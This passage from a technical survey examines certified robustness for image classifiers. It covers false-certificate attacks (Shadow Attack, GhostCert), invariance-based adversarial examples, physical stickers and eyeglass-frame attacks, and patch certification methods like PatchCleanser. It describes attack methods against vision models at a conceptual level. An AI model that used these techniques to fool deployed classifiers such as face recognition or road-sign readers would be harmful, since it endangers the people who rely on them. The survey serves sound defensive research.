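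The difference matters to a defender who accepts only images above some minimum radius. If the minimum is 0.5 at σ = 0.5, and the radii roughly follow a bell curve with the means and spreads that Ghiasi and colleagues report, this rule would reject about 75% of the attacked ImageNet images and 30% of the natural ones. On CIFAR-10 it would reject about 14% of the attacked images and 55% of the natural ones, so the filter would favour the attacker.

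The problem persisted when Ghiasi and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test at σ = 0.5 on a smoothed classifier trained with adversarial examples. The mean radius for natural images rose to 0.60, but attacked images still averaged higher, at 0.65.

The attack also works on certificates from bound propagation. Ghiasi and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 models trained with CROWN-IBP, a method that builds on interval bounds and certifies against L∞ changes. The attack searches for an image whose output bounds are tight enough to prove the wrong label. For the larger models, at a radius of 8/255, about 33% of attacked images received a certificate for the wrong label, while about 29% of natural images received one for the correct label. For the smaller models, the figures were 33% and 28%.

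These two percentages are not exact opposites, because the definition of a successful attack does not exclude images that the model mislabelled before they were altered. Some of the 33% may therefore not be the attacker's doing. If the model labelled the original image correctly, the attacker must have changed at least one colour value by more than 8 steps out of 255, and by more than 16 if the original also had a certificate. Searching for a wrong label without regard to the bounds produced far fewer certificates.

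### GhostCert

The Shadow Attack left open whether a false certificate needs such a large change. *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (Vo, Haq and colleagues, 2025) includes two ImageNet examples for comparison, in which the Shadow Attack changed the images by L2 distances of about 13. A change of that size, spread evenly over a 224×224 colour photograph, shifts each pixel's red, green and blue values by nearly 9 steps out of 255.

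The GhostCert attack changes only the parts of the picture that matter most to the classifier. It combines a map of those parts with the outlines of objects, so the edges of the altered area follow edges already in the picture. Like the Shadow Attack, it looks for changes that make the classifier give the noisy copies the same wrong label, but it keeps the changes within a fixed L2 limit of between 2 and 10. The attacker knows the model and the noise level.

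Vo and colleagues tested it on ImageNet against three defenses that use randomized smoothing: a single network, an ensemble that averages the scores of three networks, and DensePure, which uses a diffusion model to clean up the noisy copies before a large transformer classifies them. For each defense and noise level, they chose 100 images that the system had labelled correctly and certified.

Untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong label, succeeded almost 100% of the time against the ensemble at σ = 0.25, while the Shadow Attack levelled off at about 40%. At the same noise level, GhostCert succeeded on 30% to 100% of images against DensePure, depending on the size of the change, and the Shadow Attack succeeded on 30% to 65%.

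The appendix defines untargeted success as the share of images that the model no longer certifies under their original label, so these figures count abstentions as well as false certificates. When Vo and colleagues tried to force a particular label on the single network at σ = 0.5 with an L2 limit of 2, the system abstained on 84% of the images. Each of those would have counted as an untargeted success, although none received a false certificate.

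The targeted results are more informative because they count only images certified under a label the attacker chose in advance. Against the ensemble at σ = 0.25, GhostCert succeeded on more than 80% of images, compared with just over 20% for the Shadow Attack. Success was much harder to achieve with more noise. In a smaller test at σ = 0.5, with the largest permitted change, GhostCert obtained the chosen label for six of 20 images (30%), while an attack on randomly selected pixels obtained it for one. Vo and colleagues conclude that DensePure is still the most effective of the three defenses.

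The false certificates can be as large as the system is able to issue. Vo and colleagues show two photographs with original radii of 0.40 and 0.58. After the GhostCert attack, both had a radius of 1.23 under a wrong label, with L2 changes of 4 and 6. The number 1.23 comes from the sampling. Even if all n noisy copies get the same label, the certifier can only conclude that the true share is probably at least α^(1/n), where α is the permitted chance of error. As Cohen and colleagues showed, this caps the radius at

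R = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

Vo and colleagues used 1,000 copies and α = 0.001, so the lower limit on the share is 0.9931, and Φ⁻¹ of that is 2.46. Multiplying by σ = 0.5 gives a cap of 1.23.

Vo and colleagues do not give the noise level for these two photographs, but it was probably σ = 0.5, which caps the radius at 1.23. At σ = 0.25, the cap would be 0.62, so a radius of 1.23 would be impossible. At σ = 1.0, the cap would be 2.46, and the repeated value of 1.23 would be a coincidence. The Shadow Attack's radius of 1.14 on the first photograph also fits, because the formula gives that value at σ = 0.5 when 998 of the 1,000 copies agree.

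If so, every one of the 1,000 noisy copies of both altered photographs got the wrong label. A perfectly clear, untouched photograph would also get a radius of 1.23, the maximum for 1,000 copies, so no minimum radius could separate it from the altered ones. Using more copies would raise the maximum, to about 1.9 with 100,000, but the altered photographs' radii might rise too.

The certificates for the originals and the altered versions do not contradict each other, because the attacker moved each photograph farther than the sum of its two radii. For the first photograph, the radii of 0.40 and 1.23 add up to 1.63, and the attacker moved it by 4. For the second, the radii add up to 1.81, and the attacker moved it by 6.

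Vo and colleagues call their changes imperceptible, but their user study supports a weaker claim. They showed people pairs of attacked images, one made with GhostCert and one with the Shadow Attack, and asked which looked more natural. Between 58% and 74% chose the GhostCert image, depending on the size of the change. The participants did not compare the attacked images with the originals, so the study shows that GhostCert's changes are less conspicuous than the Shadow Attack's, but not whether people would notice them.

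### Why no certificate was false

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the certificate's claim is "still technically correct", and Vo and colleagues say that their attack does not invalidate the certificates. Under the rule that Carlini and colleagues proposed in 2019, these attacks do not count as breaking the defense, because the changes are larger than the defender's claim allows for.

The attacks do refute the claim when it is stated without the norm. Ghiasi and colleagues themselves describe certified classifiers as giving a rigorous guarantee "that the input is not adversarially manipulated". Wong and Kolter write in their abstract that, for new examples, the method "is guaranteed to detect all adversarial examples". Both papers elsewhere limit the guarantee to changes within a given norm and radius, but a customer who reads only the short version could reasonably believe that a certified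 image has not been altered.

The attacker has gone outside the perturbation set, as someone who rotates a picture does, but a classifier that issues certificates in use also gives its operator a signal for deciding which answers to trust. If the operator sends uncertified images to a human reviewer and accepts the rest automatically, an altered image with a certificate skips the review. An ordinary adversarial example would often be reviewed, because it tends to lie close to the decision boundary, where certificates are small or unavailable. The certificate can therefore do harm if the operator would otherwise have had more images checked by hand.

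### Certificates as a guide for attackers

Certificates can also make an attacker's search easier. Two years before the position paper, *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) described an attack that uses them in two ways. While the picture still has its original label, the attacker knows from a certificate of radius r that no change smaller than r will alter the label, so the search can take a larger step. Once the picture has a wrong label, that label has a certificate too. The attacker can then move the picture back towards the original by up to the new radius, with a guarantee that the wrong label will survive. Repeating this step further reduces the change to the original picture.

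The table compares this method with PGD, a standard gradient attack, on smoothed classifiers at σ = 0.5. All figures except the success rate cover successful attacks only.

| Dataset and attack | Success rate | Median L2 change | Excess over the certified radius | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, using certificates | 91% | 0.83 | 56% | 0.5 s |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 92% | 0.92 | 72% | 2.2 s |
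| ImageNet, using certificates | 63% | 1.14 | 127% | 4.5 s |
| ImageNet, PGD | 82% | 2.05 | 211% | 51.5 s |

On CIFAR-10, the two attacks succeeded about equally often, so it is fair to compare the sizes of their changes, and the new attack's were roughly 10% smaller. The ImageNet result is harder to interpret. The median change was 44% smaller, but the new attack failed on more than a third of the images, and those may have been the ones that needed large changes. At σ = 1.0 the gap in success widened to 52% against 91%. Measuring how far each change exceeds the certified radius for the same image partly corrects for this, and that measure also favours the new attack. A more limited test on MNIST, with a model certified by interval bounds, suggests that the idea is not specific to smoothing.

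Cullen and colleagues concede, as the others do, that their attack does not compromise the certificate of any individual image. They still consider the security illusory if the attacker knows the certificates, and advise against publishing them. Keeping the certificates secret would mainly hinder outsiders who can only submit images and read the answers. An attacker who has a copy of the model can run the certifier themselves, and the usual pessimistic threat model assumes such an attacker.

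Their attack is also useful to defenders because a successful attack gives an upper limit on the distance to the nearest image with a different label, while a certificate gives a lower limit. For a typical CIFAR-10 image, the perturbation the attack finds is 56% larger than the certified radius, so the true distance is between 1 and 1.56 times that radius. For ImageNet the range is wider, from 1 to 2.27 times, which leaves more room for better certificates, better attacks or both.

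Keeping the change small limits how large a certificate the altered image can get. Cullen and colleagues require the altered image to have a certificate, but they accept any radius above zero. If the altered image lies 1.56 times the original's radius away, its own radius can be at most 0.56 times the original's, because the two certified balls cannot overlap. GhostCert, by contrast, moved the first of its two example photographs by ten times the original radius and got a certificate three times as large. A defender who requires a large radius can therefore rule out the faintest changes, at least for images that had large certificates to begin with, but will also refuse more genuine images. For the ImageNet classifiers of Cohen and colleagues, raising the required radius from 1.0 to 2.0 reduces certified accuracy from 37% to 19%.

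## Certified predictions that ignore a real change of class

Closing the loops of a handwritten 3 on the left turns it into an 8. In MNIST, where the digits are white on black, new strokes at 40% brightness may be enough for a person to read the 8. That change stays inside an L∞ ball of radius 0.4, so a certificate for the 3 at that radius guarantees that the model will still classify the image as a 3. The attacks in the previous section worked by leaving the perturbation set, whereas here the set contains images whose class has changed, and the certificate guarantees that the model misclassifies them.

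### The labelling oracle

Describing this failure requires a source of right answers for altered images. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, assume a labelling oracle, O, which gives every possible input its true class, or a "garbage" class if the input shows nothing recognizable. In their experiments a panel of people plays this role. They start from an input x that the model f labels correctly, and define two kinds of adversarial example x* within distance ε of it:

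- A sensitivity-based example changes the model's label: f(x*) ≠ f(x).
- An invariance-based example changes the true class to another real class, but the model's label stays the same: O(x*) ≠ O(x), while f(x*) = f(x).

The definition of sensitivity-based examples, the familiar kind, leaves out the oracle because it assumes that every change smaller than ε preserves the true class. If that assumption is false, a certificate that rules out sensitivity-based examples in the ball also guarantees that every image there with a new true class is an invariance-based example. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) make the same point about robust accuracy in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*. As usually defined, robust accuracy measures stability rather than correctness, because it compares the prediction f(x′) with O(x), the true class of the original image,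 instead of O(x′), the true class of the perturbed image.

The term comes from *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), which set no limit on the size of the change. Tramèr and colleagues added a limit because the attack is trivial without one. Any ordinary 3 that a model mistakes for an 8 would count as an altered version of some 8.

A search for sensitivity-based adversarial examples can miss invariance-based ones entirely. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, built a classifier that tells points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. It measures the distance from the centre but ignores ten of the coordinates, and it still gets nearly 100% of test points right. An attacker can move any point on the inner sphere to the outer one along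 the ten ignored coordinates without changing the classifier's answer. Sensitivity-based attacks that keep each point on its own sphere find no errors on the inner sphere, though they succeed on the outer one.

### The test of the 87% certificate

*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced CROWN-IBP, the bound-propagation method that the Shadow Attack later targeted. On MNIST, CROWN-IBP reached a verified error of 12.06% at an L∞ radius of 0.4, or a certified accuracy of about 88%. Tramèr and colleagues, who give that accuracy as 87%, tested the published model on digits altered within that radius.

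They made the digits in two ways. For 100 random test digits, a program searched the training data for a similar digit of another class, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size, and then changed each pixel's value by at most 0.4 to bring it closer to that digit. One member of the team also altered 50 random digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the same limit.

Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An altered digit counted as a success if at least 70% of its evaluators agreed on a label other than the original. The evaluators were evidently careful, since they agreed unanimously on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two.

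| Altered digits, L∞ 0.4 | Number | People read a new digit | Model matches the original label | Model matches people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made by program | 100 | 37% | 96% | 63% |
| Made by hand | 50 | 88% | not given | 12% |

The paper's introduction gives 60% instead of 63%, without explaining the difference. Either way, the result is close to what the certificate implies. A model that always repeated the original label would agree with people only on the digits they had not relabelled, which is 63% of the first group and 12% of the second, and 12% is about the rate expected from guessing among ten classes.

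Tramèr and colleagues accept that the proof is correct but call their result a break of the defense. Unlike the Shadow Attack, it also counts as a break under Carlini and colleagues' rule, because every altered digit lies within the defense's claimed radius. The model keeps its label as promised, but it doesn't have 87% accuracy under attack if accuracy means giving the right answer for the image it receives. If the 50 handmade digits are representative, about 88% of test digits have a neighbour within 0.4 that people read as a different digit. About 88% also have certificates, so at least three-quarters would have both.

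That estimate depends on a small sample edited by one person, and the automated success rates are less certain than they look. For a related attack that changes a few pixels by any amount, Tramèr and colleagues report 55 successes, 34 digits that kept their label and 18 without a consensus, which add up to 107 instead of 100. In the 2019 version of the study, Jacobsen and colleagues give 48 successes under the 70% rule, which would bring the total to 100, but their table lists 55. The higher figure may include every digit for which the most popular answer changed, and so may the 37% above. The 88% for the handmade digits is explicitly based on the 70% rule.

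### What a radius of 0.4 allows

With pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a radius of 0.4 lets a white pixel fall to 0.6 and a black one rise to 0.4. An attacker can draw new grey strokes on the black background, or fade an existing stroke until it barely stands out from a lightened background. A program could still recover the original digit by rounding every pixel to black or white.

Jacobsen and colleagues describe a classifier that does this rounding before applying a neural network. It withstands nearly all L∞ changes below 0.5, but it cannot distinguish an ordinary 1 from a 1 that grey strokes have turned into a 4. Rounding hardly affects its ordinary accuracy, because most MNIST pixels are already close to black or white. The CROWN-IBP model may have learned something similar.

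At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey by setting every pixel to 0.5. That grey image belongs to every digit's perturbation set, but a classifier can give it only one label, so certified accuracy cannot exceed the share of the most common digit, which is about 11% on MNIST. At 0.4, the ranges for a black and a white pixel do not overlap, so a high certified accuracy is possible even though people no longer see the original digits.

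A certified prediction that ignores a change of class can still be correct if the system is meant to recover the original label. Suppose somebody adds grey strokes to a scanned cheque to turn a 3 into an 8. The bank wants the amount that the customer wrote, so "3" is the correct answer and the certificate is useful. The oracle in this case gives the label before tampering, not the label of the current image. A system that must read what is now in front of it, such as a road sign that has been legitimately repainted, needs an oracle that labels the current image. Readers cannot tell from "certified accuracy at 0.4" which oracle the defender has in mind.

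### When distance and meaning disagree

Tramèr and colleagues write ε*(x) for the size of the smallest change that turns x into a member of another class. Suppose the chosen distance disagrees with the oracle near x, so that some harmless change is larger than ε*(x). Then no choice of certified radius rules out errors near x. A model certified to a radius below ε*(x) may still fail on the harmless change, while one certified to a larger radius must mislabel the nearest image of the other class.

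In one ImageNet example, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the image by an L2 distance of 19. Random noise of the same L2 size leaves the bird easy to recognize. The problem is worst for small objects, because painting over one takes only a small L2 change.

Using another norm does not solve the problem either. Muthukumar and colleagues show a photograph of a rose hip with four alterations, each with an L∞ size of 240/255. Noise, motion blur and a change of colour saturation leave the fruit recognizable, but the fourth alteration produces a picture of another class. An L∞ ball around the original photograph that includes the blurred picture also includes the fourth one.

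A distance that never had this problem would always place an image closer to images of its own class than to images of other classes. Formally, if x and x₁ have the same true class and x₂ does not, then dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂). Constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a classifier that always agrees with the oracle (Tramèr et al., Lemma 4).

The proof works in both directions. Given such a distance, we can build a perfect nearest-neighbour classifier from one labelled example of each class, which for MNIST means ten images. The classifier gives a new image the label of the nearest example. It never makes a mistake, because the example from the image's own class is always nearer than the other nine. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, we can define the distance between two images as 0 if they get the same label and 1 if they do not. This distance always agrees with the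 oracle.

A defender who had the ideal distance, one whose balls can grow to include every harmless change before they reach a harmful one, would already have solved the classification problem and would not need a robustness certificate. But the lemma is about perfect agreement at every distance. A useful certificate only needs a set that contains no change of class, and a ball of radius 1/255 around an ordinary photograph almost certainly meets that condition. Defenders can still look for sets that fit the data better than an Lp ball, as *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) does with ellipsoids.

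### Why ordinary test accuracy stays high

Tramèr and colleagues use a model of how datasets are made to explain how a classifier can be this insensitive and still classify ordinary test digits well. In a simplified version, the true class of an input (x₁, x₂) is the sign of x₁, which is always 0.5 or −0.5. The second value, x₂, is 1 or −1 and has little to do with the class outside the dataset, but tidying the dataset has made the two signs agree almost every time.

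A classifier that uses only the sign of x₂ is nearly perfect on test data, and no L∞ change below 1 can alter its prediction. Suppose the input is (0.5, 1), whose class is positive. An attacker who can change each coordinate by up to 0.6 can move it to (−0.1, 1). The true class, which depends on the sign of x₁, is now negative, but the classifier still predicts positive, as its certificate guarantees. A classifier that used x₁ would be right, but its certified radius would be only 0.5. A leaderboard that ranks models by certified accuracy at radius 0.9 would therefore place it below the worse classifier, which uses x₂.

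MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, and this tidying may well have created such shortcuts. Tramèr and colleagues suggest the number of bright pixels as one, since it is a fairly good sign of an 8 in this dataset and survives changes of 0.4. They also rotated and shifted the training digits slightly to make shortcuts less reliable. Models trained this way agreed with people more often, but those trained for large radii still did worse than an undefended model.

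### Smaller radii and photographs

One objection is that 0.4 is a very large radius and MNIST an easy dataset. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only vision task on which anyone had achieved strong robustness. At a radius of 0.3, people relabelled only 21% of the automated examples and 26% of the handmade ones. The next table compares four models at that radius. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images, and ABS (Analysis by Synthesis) are both defenses without a proof of robustness. The binary version of ABS first rounds the pixels.

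| Model | Keeps the original label under a standard attack | Matches people on relabelled digits |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% |
| Binary ABS | 77% | 0% |
| L∞ adversarial training | 92% | 0% |

The last column covers only 21 digits, so the difference between 14% and 33% is four digits. The zeros are more convincing. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (Rauter, Nocker and colleagues, 2023) reports the same pattern for the 100 handmade digits that Tramèr and colleagues had published. Adversarial training at 0.3 reduced a network's agreement with people from 80.0% to 57.9%.

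Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of models at radii from 0 to 0.4. The larger the training radius, the less often the model agreed with people on the altered digits, and even models trained for radii below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one. This partly answers the objection, but it is a different kind of failure, because the test digits had changes of 0.3 or more and lay well outside the smaller balls. A certificate at 0.1 could be reasonable even if the training that produced it made the model less sensitive to larger changes that matter.

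The best evidence about class changes in photographs inside a standard ball comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model at the usual L∞ radius of 8/255, and 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked images fooled it. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then tried to classify those 2,629 images. By their criteria, 727 no longer fitted the original label. For 39% of these, most of the human raters chose the same "wrong" label as the model.

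The model changed its label on these images, so they are not invariance-based examples. But if three raters from one team are a fair substitute for the oracle, they show that at least 7% of CIFAR-10 test images have a neighbour within 8/255 that no longer clearly belongs to the original class. A certificate for the original label of such a test image would be true, but it would cover a picture that people see as ambiguous or as something else.

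In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) had treated 8/255 as safe on this dataset, 16/255 as mixed and 32/255 as often large enough to change the class. The two assessments may differ because of the models under attack. As Bartoldson and colleagues note, attacks on more robust networks produce images that fool people more easily. An attack on a weak model can succeed with meaningless noise, so it reveals little about the other images in the ball.

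Class changes do not yet limit certified defenses for photographs. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would classify about 90% of the attacked images correctly, whereas the best of Jiang and colleagues' models in the earlier table had a certified accuracy of 36.3% at the same radius. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) finds that certified training has recently improved much less than earlier papers suggested, especially at larger radii. The conflict would become pressing if progress sped up.

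Excessive invariance also occurs without robust training. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) altered CIFAR-10 pictures until they looked like coloured noise, yet an ordinary model kept the original label with almost complete confidence. A second network recognized only about 49% of them, and a pilot with five people found a gap between the model and human viewers. Neither adversarial training nor randomized smoothing reduced the attack's success. The changes had an L2 norm of about 16, far beyond any certified radius for such small pictures, and many of the altered pictures belong in the oracle's garbage class.

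### Training against both failures

Training can reduce both kinds of error if the defender can get correct labels for altered images. Rauter and colleagues added 500 class-changed digits, labelled by ten people, to adversarial training. The resulting model kept 79.0% accuracy under ordinary attacks and 71.0% on the handmade digits, compared with 88.9% and 57.9% for adversarial training alone. The human labels were essential. When they retrained an ordinary network on examples with the labels that the attack program had intended, its accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9%.

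Addepalli and colleagues avoid the need for human labels. When an attack has probably pushed an image towards another class, they train the network to output a blend of its predictions for the original image and for a more strongly altered version. The network therefore need not classify a frog that has begun to look like a deer as fully a frog. Their method outperformed earlier ones at both 8/255 and 16/255, but it doesn't provide certificates.

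The tradeoff also appears in text. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) used a certified training method that makes a language model's answer stable when an attacker replaces words with synonyms. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the success rate of synonym attacks fell from 36% to 11%. But the success rate rose from 56% to 63% for attacks that replaced one word with its opposite, in which the model kept its answer when it should have changed it. Training that pulls synonyms together and pushes opposites apart brought the rates to about 26% for synonyms and 34% for opposites, giving up some protection against the first attack for a large gain against the second.

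Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) measured the problem without human raters in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*. They studied networks that classify a node in a graph from its features and links, under attacks that add or remove links. They generated the graphs from known probabilities, so they could compute the most likely class after every change. Every network they tested kept its label after the most likely class had changed. They also proved that, for a node newly added to a graph, a classifier can have the best possible accuracy and neither kind of adversarial example if robustness is required only up to the true boundary between classes. The tradeoff therefore comes from requiring the same label throughout a fixed ball and is not inherent to robustness. Their proof uses the optimal classifier as the oracle, which they could calculate only because they had written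 the rules that generated the data.

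## Stickers and eyeglass frames against smoothed classifiers

Printed eyeglass frames can make a face-recognition system fail to recognize the wearer or identify them as somebody else. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a crime*, developed a way to compute the pattern on the frames. The attack alters one small region of the picture as strongly as a printer allows and leaves the rest unchanged. An L∞ certificate instead covers faint changes that may affect every pixel. The L2 ball around a smoothed prediction is far too small to include the frames, since even turning a 10×10 square from black to white is a change with an L2 norm of 17.3.

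### Attacks with printed objects

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, stuck black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A classifier then mistook it for the sign they had chosen in every laboratory picture and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle.

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, designed a sticker to fool image classifiers in any scene. They optimized its pattern over many photographs, placing the sticker at random positions, sizes and angles. When they put the printed sticker next to a banana, a classifier's answer changed from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99%. An attacker could download such a patch and print it without knowing anything about the scene.

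Brown, Gilmer and colleagues saw no reason for an attacker to keep a change faint if nobody looks at every input. People who do notice the sticker may take it for art. These attacks fit the third row of the table of rule sets in the first section, where the input only has to look unsuspicious.

### Smoothed classifiers under attack

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested whether models built to resist Lp changes also resist eyeglass frames and stickers. For faces, they trained a network to tell ten people apart, and it labelled 98.9% of unaltered test pictures correctly. The frames covered 6.5% of each picture, or about 3,260 pixels, and the attacker knew the model. The smoothed versions of the network used noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, with 1,000 noisy copies per picture. Their accuracy fell below 20% even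 under relatively weak attacks with few search steps, and often to nearly zero under strong ones. Adversarial training against L∞ changes of up to 8/255 worked somewhat better, but accuracy was still below 40% under strong attacks and below 70% on unaltered faces.

Smoothing held up better on road signs. The test set was 40 pictures of stop signs, and the undefended network recognized all of them when they were unaltered. Under the stronger attacks, the best smoothed model, at σ = 0.25, kept slightly more than 60% accuracy, and the best adversarially trained model kept less than 50%. Each picture counts for 2.5 percentage points, and the smoothed results varied enough between runs that Wu and colleagues averaged five.

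Training for the wrong attack explains these poor results better than the possibility that Lp attacks are so hard to resist that the models learned little from their training. Wu and colleagues tested the face models against the kind of change that each was meant to resist, and found that the training had worked. Against L2 changes of length 3, the undefended network kept 3% accuracy, while the smoothed model with σ = 1 kept 83%. The adversarially trained models also did far better than the undefended network against L∞ changes.

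The test does not separate the effect of the change's shape from the effect of its size. The frames are more concentrated than a typical L2 attack, but also much larger. Enlarging the L2 ball to contain them would probably not help, because a ball of that size around a photograph can also contain pictures of a different object, as in the goldfinch and pineapple example.

Wu and colleagues simulated all their attacks by pasting frames and stickers into digital pictures. A real attacker also has to cope with printing, lighting and viewing angle, so they regard their figures as a lower bound on robustness to real objects. That is reasonable for these particular attacks, although a better search could lower the figures. Results on the road can differ a lot. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on commercial systems and found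 that some succeeded every time against certain functions, but overall success rates were much lower than expected. One likely reason is that many commercial systems store a sign's location once they have recognized it.

### Training on rectangles

Frames and stickers both cover part of an object, and an attacker who wants to avoid suspicion has to keep that part small. Based on this observation, Wu and colleagues defined a new perturbation set that allows large changes inside one rectangle of fixed size, anywhere in the picture. They then trained networks on pictures attacked in this way. For each training picture, a program slid a grey rectangle across it to find where the rectangle harmed classification most, and then optimized the pixels inside.

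Training the stop-sign network with a 7×7 square, which covers about 5% of the picture, raised its accuracy under the sticker attack to over 90%, and it still recognized every unaltered stop sign. Training with rectangles also made the face networks much more robust to the eyeglass frames, even though glasses are not shaped like a rectangle. This is stronger evidence for the mismatch than the L2 test, because here training on a more realistic set of attacks improved robustness.

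The improvement came without a proof and did not carry over to every object. *FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which shares two authors with the first study, retrained five face-recognition systems in the same way and tested them against a simulated cloth face mask with a coarse grid of colours on it. The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on four of the five systems. One system kept over 70% accuracy against frames and stickers but was very vulnerable to the mask. On another, retraining cut the mask's success rate from 100% to 24% but helped much less against frames and stickers.

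### How a patch certificate works

*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) broke two uncertified patch defenses and then introduced the first certified one. Under a 42×42 patch on ImageNet, one of the uncertified defenses kept 78% accuracy when the attacker ignored the defense and 14% when the attacker took it into account.

Chiang and colleagues' certifier uses interval bound propagation with different starting intervals. Every pixel inside the patch gets the interval from 0 to 1, because the attacker may paint anything there, and every other pixel keeps its exact value. The patch could be anywhere, so the certifier repeats the calculation for each position, or 784 times for a 5×5 patch on a 32×32 picture. On CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy for that patch size was 30.3%. They did not expect the method to scale to ImageNet.

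Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, found a method that works with any classifier. It hides parts of the picture behind blank squares, or masks, and compares the answers. S(x) contains every picture that differs from x only inside one square of up to a stated size, at any position and with any content. For a 224×224 picture and a 32×32 patch, which is 2% of the pixels, the default settings give 36 masks of 64×64 pixels on a 6×6 grid. The masks overlap, so at least one of them covers the whole patch wherever it is. The defense classifies a received picture as follows:

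1. It applies each mask on its own and classifies the 36 results. If they all get the same label, the defense returns that label.
2. Otherwise, it takes each mask whose label differs from the majority's and adds every possible second mask. If all of these versions keep the first mask's label, the defense returns that label.
3. If no minority label passes the second round, the defense returns the majority label.

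To certify a clean test picture with a known label, the certifier classifies it under all 666 pairs of masks, including each mask paired with itself. If every classification is correct, no patch in S(x) can change the defense's output.

To see why, suppose an attacker adds a patch to such a picture, and let M be a mask that covers it. With M in place, the patched and clean pictures are identical, so the classifier gives the correct label whatever second mask we add. A wrong label therefore cannot be unanimous in the first round, because the classifier gives the correct label under M. A wrong label cannot pass the second round either, because M is one of the second masks and the classifier is again correct when it is applied. If the correct label is in the minority after the first round, it passes the second round with M as the first mask, and the defense returns it. This holds whatever the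 patch shows and however the network works.

With a vision transformer as the classifier, PatchCleanser reached 62.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a patch covering 2% of the image. Its accuracy on unattacked images was 83.9%, less than a percentage point below that of the undefended network.

### Larger patches and other shapes

In the 224×224 example, the first mask in each row covers pixel columns 0 to 63 and the second covers columns 33 to 96. A patch 33 pixels wide that starts at column 32 extends one column beyond the first mask and starts one column before the second, so no mask hides it completely. One exposed column may not help the attacker, but the proof no longer applies.

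A defender can prepare for a stronger attacker by using larger masks or more of them, but this lowers certified accuracy. The table gives Xiang and colleagues' figures for ImageNet. The last three rows are based on 500 random pictures.

| What the attacker may add | Share of pixels | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One 32×32 square | 2% | 62.1% |
| One 64×64 square | 8% | 46.1% |
| One 112×112 square | 25% | 20.5% |
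| One square | 1% | 68.2% |
| One rectangle of any proportions | 1% | 49.8% |
| Two squares | 1% each | 45.8% |

Two small squares reduce certified accuracy about as much as one square with four times their total area, because the certifier has to check the image under four masks at once. Shape matters too. Chiang and colleagues note that a certificate for a square covers any shape that fits inside it, but a line of 25 pixels does not fit inside a 5×5 square. When they certified their MNIST network against such lines, certified accuracy fell from 59.7% to 32.4%. On CIFAR-10 it fell only from 30.3% to 29.0%.

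Of the three attacks at the start of this section, only the toaster patch clearly fits the standard set. The stop sign had several stickers, and a single square would have to contain all of them. The eyeglass frames fill 6.5% of the picture but stretch across the face. If they span half the picture's width, the defender has to certify a 112×112 square. In *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), the attacker puts a dotted sticker on the camera itself, and the dots are scattered across the view, so they don't fit into one small square either.

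A patch certificate also doesn't replace an Lp certificate. Its perturbation set excludes pictures in which every pixel is slightly brighter, so it would not cover the altered moon-landing photograph from the first section. A proof about patches is more relevant to someone worried about stickers than a proof about an L2 ball, but the defender now has to justify the number, size and shape of the patches instead of a norm and a radius. Xiang and colleagues list the need to estimate patch size and shape in advance as a limitation of their method.

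Some sets are even more specific. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) describes a certificate for a picture of a stop sign with a sunbeam across it. The set contains every version of the picture in which pixels inside one irregular triangle are brighter. The method proves robustness for a growing share of this set, with a target of 90%. That may be good enough for sunlight, but an attacker would look for errors in the remaining 10%.

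### Certified patch defenses in 2025 and 2026

Uncertified patch defenses still fail often. The attack in *IAP* (2025) uses a patch that people can hardly see, and it got past all six defenses tested. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), one uncertified defense withstood an attack designed against it, but another was easy to bypass. A patch certificate covers any patch that fits inside the square, however visible it is.

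When attacks stay inside the certified perturbation set, test results have matched the theory. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports patch attacks on certified detectors, which raise an alarm instead of recovering the label. Every detector withstood a larger share of the attacks than its certificate guaranteed.

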